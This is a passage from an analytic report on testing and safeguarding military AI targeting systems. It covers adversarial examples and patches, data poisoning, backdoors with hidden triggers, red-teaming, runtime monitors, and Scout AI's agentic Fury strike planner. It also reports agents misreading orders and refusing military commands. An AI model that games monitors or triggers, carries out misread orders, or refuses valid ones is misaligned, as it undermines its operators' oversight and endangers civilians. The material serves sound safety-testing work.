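can alter the answer, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is 0.64. Because the software estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds with very high probability instead of absolute certainty.

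*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) certified correct answers for 71% of test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, against changes of size up to 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's colour values, each measured from 0 to 1. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a sticker that covers 1% of the picture and alters each value it covers by half its range has a size of about 19, nearly 40 times the certified limit.

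A certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so a network that wrongly labels a bus as a tank can have a certificate for that label. Certificates also don't cover ordinary decoys, which change the whole object.

### What GARD and SABER have reported

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on the problem. DARPA (2019) introduced one of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), with the example of a self-driving car whose software read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. According to DARPA's programme summary, *GARD*, existing defences tend to work only against particular attacks. GARD set out to develop a theory of these weaknesses and to build defences against broad categories of attack.

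GARD's clearest products are research tools, including Armory, a platform for testing defences against known attacks, and APRICOT, a set of images for studying how well misleading patches work in the real world. The programme also developed the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that DARPA (2021) says began outside it.

GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and DARPA passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Turek told an audience that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses", but neither DefenseScoop's report nor DARPA's summary includes a success rate. Without one, it is hard to judge how far GARD progressed beyond defences that stop only particular attacks.

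DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on testing. Its summary, *SABER*, acknowledges that researchers have mostly tried adversarial attacks in controlled conditions and have not demonstrated them in operational settings. It concludes that the risks to military systems remain "largely unknown". Mud, distance and bad light might spoil a carefully designed pattern, but attackers might also find weaknesses that nobody has tested.

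SABER plans to build a "red team", a group that plays the enemy. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a roughly two-year programme that tests ground vehicles first, then drones. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argues that earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the red team must consider effects on multiple sensors. The ground vehicle carries cameras and lidar, and the drone carries ordinary and thermal cameras, so the exercises could show how often different sensors make errors at the same time. DARPA also plans to give the red team different amounts of information about each system, which should show how much an attacker needs to know.

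DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER yet, and some of the work is recent. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract in May.

### Are people harder to deceive?

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, argue that deception strengthens the case for human control. The title comes from an experiment in which a network labelled slightly altered pictures of school buses as ostriches. No human operator would make that mistake, so an operator could act as a "fail-safe". They add that no patch exists for such attacks, because the weakness is inherent in current deep learning methods.

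People also misidentify targets. NATO pilots bombed decoys and refugees in Kosovo, and the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter in 1988. But people and software often make different mistakes, so an operator can catch some of the software's errors, just as a second sensor can. An operator still recognises a bus with a sticker that misleads the software, but may make the same mistake as the software when viewing a good decoy through the weapon's own camera. Human control is therefore a better defence against adversarial examples than against decoys, unless the operator has another source of information.

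The operator also needs time to look at the object, and must not simply trust the software's label the way the Patriot crew did in 2003. The software's explanations may not help. Amoroso and colleagues describe a network that correctly identified a truck in a slightly altered picture, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky.

Software mistakes can also spread further than human ones. If a trick has a 5% chance of fooling any one human crew, and the crews judge independently, it will fool about five crews out of 100. But a hundred weapons with the same recogniser are likely to succeed or fail together. Even if the average number of mistakes is the same, a trick that works on one weapon could cause a hundred wrongful attacks before anyone understands why.

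### Who answers for misdirected fire?

The law of war permits most countermeasures as ruses. If a bomb misses its target because of a deception, the side that dropped it is still the attacker, so that side must distinguish civilians from lawful targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, including against tricks it can foresee. Kwik asks when these duties should pass to the side that deceived the weapon.

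The *Oslo Manual* (2020), a non-binding statement of the law by a group of experts, gives great weight to what people intend when they interfere with an enemy's weapon. The lawyer William Boothby adds the idea of a "parry", in which someone turns violence away from its intended object without choosing a new one. Kwik gives more weight to whether the harm was foreseeable.

| What the deceiver does | Who has the attacker's duties, according to the manual or Boothby | Kwik's view |
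|---|---|---|
| Directs the weapon at chosen targets | The deceiver | The deceiver |
| Intends it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately | The deceiver | The deceiver |
| Foresees indiscriminate strikes but does not intend them | The weapon's user | The deceiver |
| Turns fire away with no idea where it will land | The weapon's user | Usually the weapon's user |

The disagreement in the third row matters most for civilians. Suppose a deceiver uses a pattern to make a weapon waste ammunition on tanks that don't exist. This may endanger nobody in an empty field, but in a town some of the shots will foreseeably hit civilians. Kwik would require the deceiver to weigh and reduce that harm, because the weapon's user often cannot detect such a pattern before it takes effect. If the deceiver has no such duty, nobody is in a position to protect the civilians.

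Under Kwik's approach, the user would still be responsible for checking that the weapon is reliable enough and for responding to signs of interference. The approach is also harder to apply when the deception takes effect long afterwards. Someone who corrupts a weapon's training data, for example, may not know where or when the enemy will use the weapon.

Pretending to have protected status, such as by misusing the red cross emblem, can be perfidy, which the law forbids. Kwik is less sure that it is perfidy to use a pattern that makes software label a soldier as Red Cross staff. He prefers to read the rule as covering the deception of people, not machines, although the case for perfidy is stronger if an operator cancels an attack because of the false label. On that reading, armies could exploit protected labels without breaking the rule against perfidy. This would probably endanger real medics,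 because designers who could no longer trust those labels might make their weapons ignore them.

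## How much can testing show before a weapon is used?

Testing can show that a weapon seldom fails under conditions like those in the tests. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.01%. Simulation and a careful choice of trials make testing cheaper, but they still cover only the situations that testers thought to include. To predict what happens in other situations, testers need to know how the software makes its decisions, and they usually don't know this when the software uses neural networks.

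### Verification, validation and two kinds of testing

Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, while validation checks whether it does what its users need. Suppose the specification requires a target recogniser to label 95% of a set of tank photographs correctly. A recogniser that scores 97% passes verification. But if every photograph shows a clean tank in sunshine, it may miss muddy tanks in the rain and so fail validation. The Patriot system that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had a validation problem, because its software followed its stored criteria but those criteria were too broad.

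Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a weapon, mainly to find faults early. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the weapon under realistic conditions so that the buyer can judge whether it is good enough for its mission. The Department of Defense covers the first in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the second in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

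Testers also have to choose what to measure. Precision is the share of objects labelled as targets that really are targets, and recall is the share of real targets that the system finds. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, says that a targeting mission may need high precision even if that lowers recall, while a surveillance mission may need the opposite. The American think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical scores may also be a poor guide to success in the field. A system that finds 2% more tanks but takes ten seconds longer could be the worse choice in a fast-moving fight.

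### What a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon fails with probability q in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − q)ⁿ. A clean record is good evidence against a high failure rate, because a weapon that often failed would be unlikely to produce one. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set the probability of a clean record to 5%:

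(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

For small q, the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q, so

q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At ten trials a day, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years. A software update during that time could make the earlier trials a poor guide to the new version.

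Even a weapon with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% it has to demonstrate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. After one failure, the testers would need 473 trials in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

These figures depend on the trials being independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten flights over each of 30 vehicles. If the recogniser classifies each vehicle the same way on all ten flights, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is 9.5%.

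The trials must also resemble the weapon's actual use. If only six of the 300 trials took place in fog, the limit for fog alone is

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

A weapon with a perfect trial record could therefore fail in more than a third of its uses on a foggy coast. If the trials didn't include snow, the record gives no upper limit on its failure rate in snow. More trials in good weather would not help with either problem.

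### Covering more conditions with fewer trials

Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by choosing the conditions deliberately. Holding 150 of the 300 trials in fog would lower the limit for fog from 39% to 2%, although it would raise the limit for clear weather to 2%. They can then calculate an overall limit from the share of real uses they expect in each kind of weather.

But weather is only one factor. Others include the light, the season, the ground, the distance, the viewing angle, the type of vehicle, its paint, jamming and nearby traffic. If each of ten factors has four levels, there are

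4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

combinations, which is far too many to try. Combinatorial testing covers small groups of factors instead. In its simplest form, called pairwise testing, every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. With three factors of two levels each, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Light | Weather | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
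| 1 | Day | Clear | Parked |
| 2 | Day | Fog | Moving |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Moving |
| 4 | Night | Fog | Parked |

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 720 combinations. A single test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all.

Pairwise testing relies on the assumption that most failures need only one or two conditions, such as fog together with darkness. Studies of conventional software by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology support this. Neural networks may not fail the same way, since they can respond to complicated mixtures of conditions. In the small example, a recogniser that failed only on vehicles moving through fog at night would pass all four tests. With ten factors, 30 tests could cover at most 47% of the combinations of three conditions.

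The Department of Defense manual lists combinatorial testing among the methods testers should use and calls it "pseudo-exhaustive". That term overstates the coverage of pairwise testing, which may try each pair of conditions only once. If a recogniser fails one time in ten when fog and darkness coincide, a single trial will miss the fault 90% of the time. A few dozen tests are a good way to find which conditions need more trials, but they cannot show that failures are rare.

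### What simulation adds

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, and it can put a school bus next to a target without endangering anyone. The manual includes simulation in its plans for testing rare and dangerous conditions, but only as a complement to live tests.

A simulation is useful only if it resembles reality in the ways that matter to the weapon. Let m be the share of real uses that involve something the simulation leaves out. The overall failure rate is then

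F = (1 − m) · f_simulated + m · f_missing

where f_simulated and f_missing are the failure rates in the situations that the simulation covers and leaves out. Three million clean runs would put an upper limit of one in a million on the first rate, provided the simulation is accurate for those situations. But if it leaves out 1% of real uses, the overall rate could still be about 1%, and another three million runs would not change that.

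The gap between simulation and reality can be large, as it was for the radar recognisers that Rainey and colleagues trained on simulated images.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US Department of Defense, describes a "catch-22" in using simulation to test neural networks. Testers have to confirm that the simulator represents the features that affect the weapon's decisions, but they can't identify those features if they don't know how the network decides. For example, a simulator might show every vehicle at the right size and temperature but leave out dust on the road that affects the network's decisions.

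Some teams try to avoid this problem by scanning an entire test range with lasers and reproducing it in detail in simulation. According to Porter and colleagues, this takes a great deal of effort, and the simulation may run more slowly than real time and still represents only that range. Recordings from real missions are more realistic, but they don't change in response to what the system being tested does. A drone that cannot identify an object with confidence might fly around it for a better view, but the recording contains only the view the original drone had.

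For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate, Porter and colleagues recommend an approach like the training of junior doctors. The armed forces would first let the system perform only its least risky task, under supervision, while the software recorded what it would have done if allowed to do more. A drone might fly reconnaissance missions and log each vehicle it would have attacked, for analysts to check later. This could produce thousands of realistic trials without a shot fired. The analysts would still need a reliable way to identify each vehicle, and the enemy may behave differently once the drones start shooting.

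### Searching for failures

Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare faults. If a recogniser fails in one scene out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 random scenes for a 95% chance of seeing a single failure. An automated search can often find one sooner by looking for scenes in which the recogniser is close to making a mistake:

1. Start with a simulated scene that the recogniser labels correctly, such as a bus on a road, and record how far the score for "bus" is ahead of the score for "tank".
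2. Make a small change to the light, the weather, the angle or the bus's position.
3. Keep the change if it narrows the gap between the scores, and undo it if not.
4. Repeat until the label changes or no further change narrows the gap, then start again with another scene.

The manual also names two methods that are easy to automate. Fuzz testing feeds the software random and unexpected inputs to see whether it breaks. Differential testing gives the same input to several similar programs and looks for disagreements. If one recogniser labels an object a bus and another labels it a tank, testers know that at least one is wrong without identifying the object themselves. However, this method misses the error if both recognisers make the same mistake.

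Finding a failure this way helps the developers if it also occurs outside the simulator. But because the search deliberately looks for bad cases, finding ten failures doesn't show whether they will affect one use in a hundred or one in a million. Finding none is only weak evidence that the system has no failures, because the search may have started in the wrong places or changed the wrong things.

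Porter and colleagues argue that testers should look for surprises as well as failures. If a recogniser does well where the testers expected it to do badly, they have misunderstood how it works, and their other predictions are less trustworthy. Commanders can plan around bad behaviour if they know when to expect it. This is a sensible way to test predictability, and testers could apply it by writing down what they expect before each trial and then counting how often they were right.

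### Testing against an enemy who adapts

The formula for a test record with no failures assumes that failures turn up by chance, but an enemy looks for them. If a weakness arises in only one of every 10,000 ordinary uses, 300 random trials have a 97% chance of missing it. If an enemy discovers the weakness and can reproduce the conditions that trigger it, the weakness may affect most of the weapon's uses.

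A red team can find some of these weaknesses first. It should be able to change its tactics after each trial, because testing against a fixed list of tricks mainly measures how well the weapon copes with those tricks. Porter and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a red team can develop a new way to exploit a system and how quickly the developers can counter it. If a new trick takes a week to develop and the remedy takes six months, a good test result won't stay reliable for long.

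The National Academies found that research on attacks against AI was a poor guide to the risk in combat. Most of it assumed attackers had unrestricted access to the model, which the Air Force's normal security should prevent. Researchers had also tested attacks and defences on standard datasets, which are inadequate for simulating operational attacks. They had designed the defences to stop known attacks, and they did not understand well how such attacks affect people working with AI.

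The point about access is only partly reassuring. The same chapter acknowledges that an attack developed on a more accessible model may also work on the one in the weapon. A red team that never sees the weapon's software may therefore still be a realistic threat.

No red team can find some hidden faults. A backdoor, for example, is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and there are far too many possible triggers to try them all. The National Academies suggest that testers plant a backdoor of their own and check whether the model's monitoring system detects it when it takes effect.

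### Why testers ask how a system decides

Test pilots fly an aircraft near the edges of its safe range of speeds and heights, and aerodynamics gives them good reason to believe that it will also be safe in between. Porter and colleagues argue that nothing similar supports conclusions about how a neural network will behave in situations that weren't tested. Aircraft all obey the same physics, whereas two networks may make their decisions in completely different ways, and both may differ from the way a person would decide.

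A self-driving car, for example, has to detect the edge of the road. In many places the ground rises at the edge, because of a kerb or a bank. The car might learn to look for this rise and pass every test on roads of that kind. On a mountain road where the ground drops away instead, it would drive off the cliff. The car would be using the same rule as before, so a tester who knew the rule could have predicted the accident, but not one who knew only the test results.

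An anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous device that responds to pressure, so testers don't need thousands of trials to know that it can't tell a soldier from a child. Testers need fewer trials the better they understand how a system decides, because they can work out many of the results in advance.

Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to obtain a model of each system's decisions, showing which information it uses and how, and then to check that model in trials. This is easiest if the designers build the software from parts with known inputs and outputs. One part might find edges in an image, another might assemble the edges into shapes, and a third might match the shapes to vehicles. Testers can check each part separately, then test larger and larger combinations, because small errors add up. If five parts each work correctly 98% of the time and any error spoils the result,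 the whole chain works only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

A single large network is harder to examine. Testers can vary its inputs and measure which ones change the output, but Porter and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of data and expertise. Early attempts to link the inner layers of networks to features such as wheels or roads were "extremely labor intensive" and had mixed success. Software built from readable rules is easier to understand but usually performs worse, so developers have a strong reason to choose the network.

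Companies may also refuse, for purely commercial reasons, to explain their products, which can leave testers knowing less about a weapon than its developers do. Every programme the researchers had dealt with declined to share information about its system's decision-making, and some would not even let testers install recording equipment. Porter and colleagues recommend that the government acquire rights to the decision software and the data it produces, though they expect resistance.

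The case for understanding a system's decisions seems strong, but performance tests are still necessary because a plausible explanation of those decisions can be wrong. For example, tests showed that accurate radar recognisers relied heavily on the background, when it would have been easy to assume they were using the vehicles themselves.

### What the National Academies found and the Pentagon required

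In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined how the Air Force tests AI. The Air Force had 75 years of experience testing aircraft and weapons. But according to Federal News Network, the study found that it lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI with nearly the same rigour, partly because it had designed its test facilities for physical weapons. The network also reported that other federal agencies had the same difficulty. According to Blatt's *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023), the study called for immediate and sustained investment in testing, staff, data and research.

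The armed forces may not even know which of their systems need such tests. Porter and colleagues report that the Pentagon's AI centre once asked weapons programmes to say whether they used AI. None replied, although the centre had itself counted several hundred.

The most useful requirement in the Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on operational testing is that testers keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. This set must include examples unlike the training data. Keeping the data hidden prevents developers from choosing software that happens to suit the test. Suppose they build 100 recognisers that are all correct 90% of the time, and try each on the same 300 images. If the errors are independent, the luckiest recogniser will typically score about 94%. The developers may report that score in good faith, but the recogniser will still be correct only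 90% of the time on new images.

Even a test on secret images can overstate how well a system will work in new places if the images come from the same places as the training data. Shaya's radar classifiers, for example, did well on images left out of training when the scenes were familiar, but badly on images from new scenes. The manual addresses this by requiring the independent data to represent the conditions in which the armed forces will use the system.

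Other provisions respond to the problems that Porter and colleagues described. Programme managers must give testers access to training data and technical details of the models. Operational tests must examine how well users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, both inside and outside its operating envelope. A weapon that performed well but kept surprising its users could therefore get a poor evaluation.

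The manual's biggest gap is that, as issued, it does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as most target recognisers do. The department planned to add the other two once suitable testing methods had matured, but developers have started using both kinds of AI without waiting for those methods.

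### What mathematical proof can cover

Unlike trials, formal verification proves mathematically that a program will behave in a certain way for every input in a specified range, including inputs that nobody has tried. For a neural network, the simplest method calculates the lowest and highest values that each internal number could take.

Suppose a tiny network receives two brightness values, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4, and calculates

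h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

y = 2h₁ + h₂

It labels the image a bus if y is above 0.05. Over the whole range, h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is at least 0.1, so y is at least 0.1. This proves that the label is "bus" for all of the infinitely many permitted pairs of values.

The method is fast but too cautious. It combines the lowest h₁, which requires a high x₂, with the lowest h₂, which requires a low x₂, and x₂ cannot be both at once. The true minimum of y is 0.3. If the network required y to be above 0.2, the label would still always be "bus", but this calculation would fail to prove it. In a large network, the limits get looser with each layer until they are useless.

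An exact proof has to cover both possibilities for each "max": that it gives zero or a positive number. With 300 of them, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that could rule out most of the cases without checking them one by one. They tested it on experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 artificial neurons. They proved, for example, that the networks would never advise that the way was clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching within a specified range of distances and speeds. The program found a violation of another rule, and some checks ran out of time.

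Later tools can handle some image networks with millions of internal numbers, but they usually prove only that small changes to one particular image won't change the label the network gives it. This is the same kind of guarantee as certified robustness, with the same limits.

Apart from the problem of size, a useful rule for a weapon is hard to write. The rule for the aircraft was easy to write down because the networks received distances, angles and speeds. A rule for a weapon might be "never label a civilian bus as a tank", but the weapon receives pixels, and nobody has a formula that picks out every possible image of a bus. The formula would have to include buses at night, behind trees and with broken windows, and exclude lorries that look like them. Anyone with such a formula could use it to recognise buses and would hardly need the network.

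The word "civilian" adds to the difficulty, because whether a bus is civilian depends on who is using it, and the image may not show that. Formal verification is much better suited to the simple rules that operate alongside a recogniser, such as a ban on attacks outside a permitted area. Engineers can express that rule in coordinates and prove that the software follows it, as long as the weapon's estimate of its own position is accurate.

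### Planners that make up their own methods

In February 2026, the Californian start-up Scout AI released a video of a strike that its software, Fury, had planned and carried out. According to Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, an AI model with more than 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) drew up the plan and delegated tasks to models with about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to its position and released the drones, which searched for the target, an unarmed truck. One drone flew into the truck and detonated an explosive charge.

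Accounts of the human role differ but could all be true, since a person can approve a plan and then watch without intervening. Scout AI (2026) says in its press release that the commander approved the plan beforehand and that a human supervised the mission. Jacobs reports that the software carried out the strike without real-time human intervention, and Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare* calls it "fully autonomous". Whether Fury counts as an autonomous weapon under the American definition depends on whether the commander had selected that particular truck.

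The demonstration is weak evidence that the system is reliable. One success in one trial is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 95%. Companies also choose which videos to release. Jacobs reports that Scout AI expected the system to need at least another year of development before it was ready for deployment.

The larger problem is deciding what to test. A recogniser with ten classes can mislabel an object in nine ways, but a planner that chooses among ten actions at each of eight steps can produce 100 million different plans. Fury's choices are less restricted than that. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes how it accepts orders in ordinary language, such as to find a red vehicle, and works out ways around obstacles that its code does not explicitly cover. Testers would have to consider what it does if there are two red vehicles,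 if the vehicle is orange, or if the commander words the order slightly differently. Combinatorial testing needs a list of factors and levels, and nobody can list every order a commander might give. Exact proofs that are difficult for 300 artificial neurons are infeasible for a model with 100 billion parameters.

The commander's approval reduces the risk but does not remove it. Fury adjusts the plan as the situation changes, so the drones may end up doing something quite different from what the commander approved. Researchers quoted by Defense One (2026) point out that a system of AI agents can misinterpret an instruction, unlike a drone that follows fixed waypoints. They add that armed forces have no way to detect or measure such failures.

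An agent may also refuse an order. Defense One cites a paper in which agents derived from well-known language models rejected military commands about 98% of the time. That figure may not apply to Fury, because Scout AI retrains commercial models for military work. But retraining a model to refuse less often could also make it more likely to carry out a mistaken order, so testers would have to check both whether it refuses valid orders and whether it carries out mistaken ones.

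Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, supports the military use of AI but told Wired that such models are hard to verify, according to Jacobs. For an Army contract, Scout AI hired an outside firm, Edge Case Research, to validate its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The quality of that argument will depend heavily on how narrowly it defines the use.

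Dividing the task would make testing more manageable. Porter and colleagues point out that if a system sets itself intermediate goals, testers can evaluate each one separately instead of running the whole mission every time. They could separately test how Fury searches a road, identifies a truck and moves a drone into position. The developers could also restrict the planner to a short list of actions that had passed these tests. The planner would then be less able to improvise, which is one of its main selling points. It could also still combine safe actions into a dangerous plan. For example, it might correctly send a drone to a village to look for a truck and identify one of the right type, then attack it without checking whether it was the one the commander meant.

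## How can a weapon be kept within the conditions it was tested for?

Engineers can limit where a weapon operates, how long it operates and how many times it may attack. They can also add a simple program that takes over when the weapon approaches a limit. A program like this has saved F-16 pilots from flying into the ground. Building one for target choice is much harder, because a simple program can check an aircraft's height but not whether a lorry is civilian. Software updates are another problem, since the new version may behave differently from the one that passed the tests.

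### Limits that need no understanding of the scene

A weapon's operating envelope is the range of places, times, conditions and targets for which the armed forces have tested and approved it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) sets out such an envelope for a test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation behind another. The flights had to take place in daylight with no adversary, follow scenarios the team had already tried in simulation, and have a safety pilot ready to take control.

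A weapon can use a clock, a counter and an estimate of its position to block attacks outside a set area, after a set time or beyond a set number, without having to identify the target. A limit on the class of target is weaker, because the weapon usually relies on its recogniser to assign the class. Air defence is a partial exception, since speed and trajectory can define the class.

Such limits make the outcome easier to foresee even if the recogniser stays the same. Suppose d civilian vehicles appear per square kilometre per hour, and the recogniser labels a share e of them as targets. Over an area A and a time t, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

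N = d · A · t · e

The table assumes two vehicles per square kilometre per hour and one error in 200.

| Area | Time | Civilian vehicles | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 10 hours | 2,000 | 10 |
| 100 km² | 30 minutes | 100 | 0.5 |
| 4 km² | 30 minutes | 4 | 0.02 |

A commander can also look over four square kilometres beforehand, and testers can run trials on similar ground. A cap on the number of attacks limits the worst case. A weapon capped at two attacks can make at most two wrongful ones, even if its recogniser mislabels every vehicle. But the cap does not prevent those two, and a hundred such weapons could still make 200 wrongful attacks.

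PAX uses similar reasoning to explain why gun systems such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper have caused less concern than newer weapons. These guns stay close to their users, who know roughly where they will fire and can switch them off if the surroundings change. PAX adds that some weapons require the user to set limits for each mission, while others offer several pre-programmed modes. It says that having to set limits forces the user to think about the mission, but that a user in a hurry could enter the wrong ones.

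A weapon can keep within a limit only as reliably as it can measure what is being limited, such as its position. Suppose jamming blocks satellite navigation, and the error in a drone's estimate of its position grows by 10 metres a minute. After 20 minutes the drone must stay 200 metres inside its boundary to be sure of not crossing it. If the permitted area is a square one kilometre wide, the drone can then use only 36% of it.

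### How a simple program can supervise a complex one

Runtime assurance enforces limits on a controller that nobody can fully verify. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe its usual parts in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, does the normal work. A monitor checks its commands, and a backup controller can perform one or more simple, safe manoeuvres.

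The monitor has to look ahead, because a vehicle can be within its limits and already beyond saving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but it cannot stop in time. If the brakes slow a car at a rate a, and the wall is a distance d away, the car can stop only if its speed v satisfies

v² ≤ 2 · a · d

At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore intervene at least 40 metres from the wall.

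A common version repeats the following steps many times a second.

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the vehicle would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre, such as braking or turning away.
4. If the simulated manoeuvre stays within every limit and ends in a safe state, such as standing still or circling at a constant height, the vehicle obeys the command.
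5. If not, the backup controller takes over.

The monitor passes a command only if a safe manoeuvre will still be available afterwards, so the vehicle always has one to fall back on if the next command fails the check. This is true regardless of how the primary controller works, so engineers can retrain a neural network controller without verifying the monitor again.

The guarantee holds only if the sensors are right and the monitor's model of the vehicle is accurate. Limits can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time, and a system that deals with the most urgent danger first may climb and cross the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for cyber-attack. They advise against it where a simple controller would be enough, and say that the primary controller must still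 merit some confidence.

### The F-16s that pulled themselves up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies runtime assurance to a human pilot. Doby (2014) explains in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* that it predicts crashes from a digital terrain map and the aircraft's position and velocity. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

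In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives totals of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the higher one may be more recent. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal accidents in which F-16 pilots fly into terrain.

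The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore had test pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to make the system wait until an alert pilot would already have acted.

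A weapon that searches for targets could have a monitor that intervenes more readily, because an unnecessary intervention usually means only a missed target. But crews might switch off a monitor that often blocked valid attacks.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to test flight software. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that a team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The flights ran from December 2022 to September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). They included mock dogfights between the X-62A, controlled by machine-learning software, and an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the software, but never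 had to during the dogfights.

The changes average almost 5,000 lines per flight. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reported that the team sometimes revised the software within a day, and Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that the team sometimes uploaded revisions in mid-flight. The flights show that a careful team can test fast-changing software in a dangerous setting, but they give little evidence of how often that software fails. Even if one unchanged version had completed all 21 flights perfectly, its failure rate could still have been as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence. Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the test pilot school, told reporters in 2024 that there was no route to certifying an aircraft flown by machine learning.

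In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a runtime monitor on the same aircraft. In 14 tests over five flights, it enforced limits on height, position and g-force while a human pilot deliberately tried to break them. Instead of switching suddenly to the backup manoeuvre, it blended the two commands:

u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup

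Here λ is close to 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the limit. The pilot therefore kept some control most of the time, and the aircraft could fly along a boundary without crossing it.

The monitor kept the aircraft within its height and position limits, but the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the monitor used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to its controls. The paper counts all 14 tests as successes, which seems fair for such small overshoots. Designers would still need to add a margin to any limit that the aircraft must never exceed. The paper also presents the method as suitable for AI pilots, but these flights tested it only with a human pilot.

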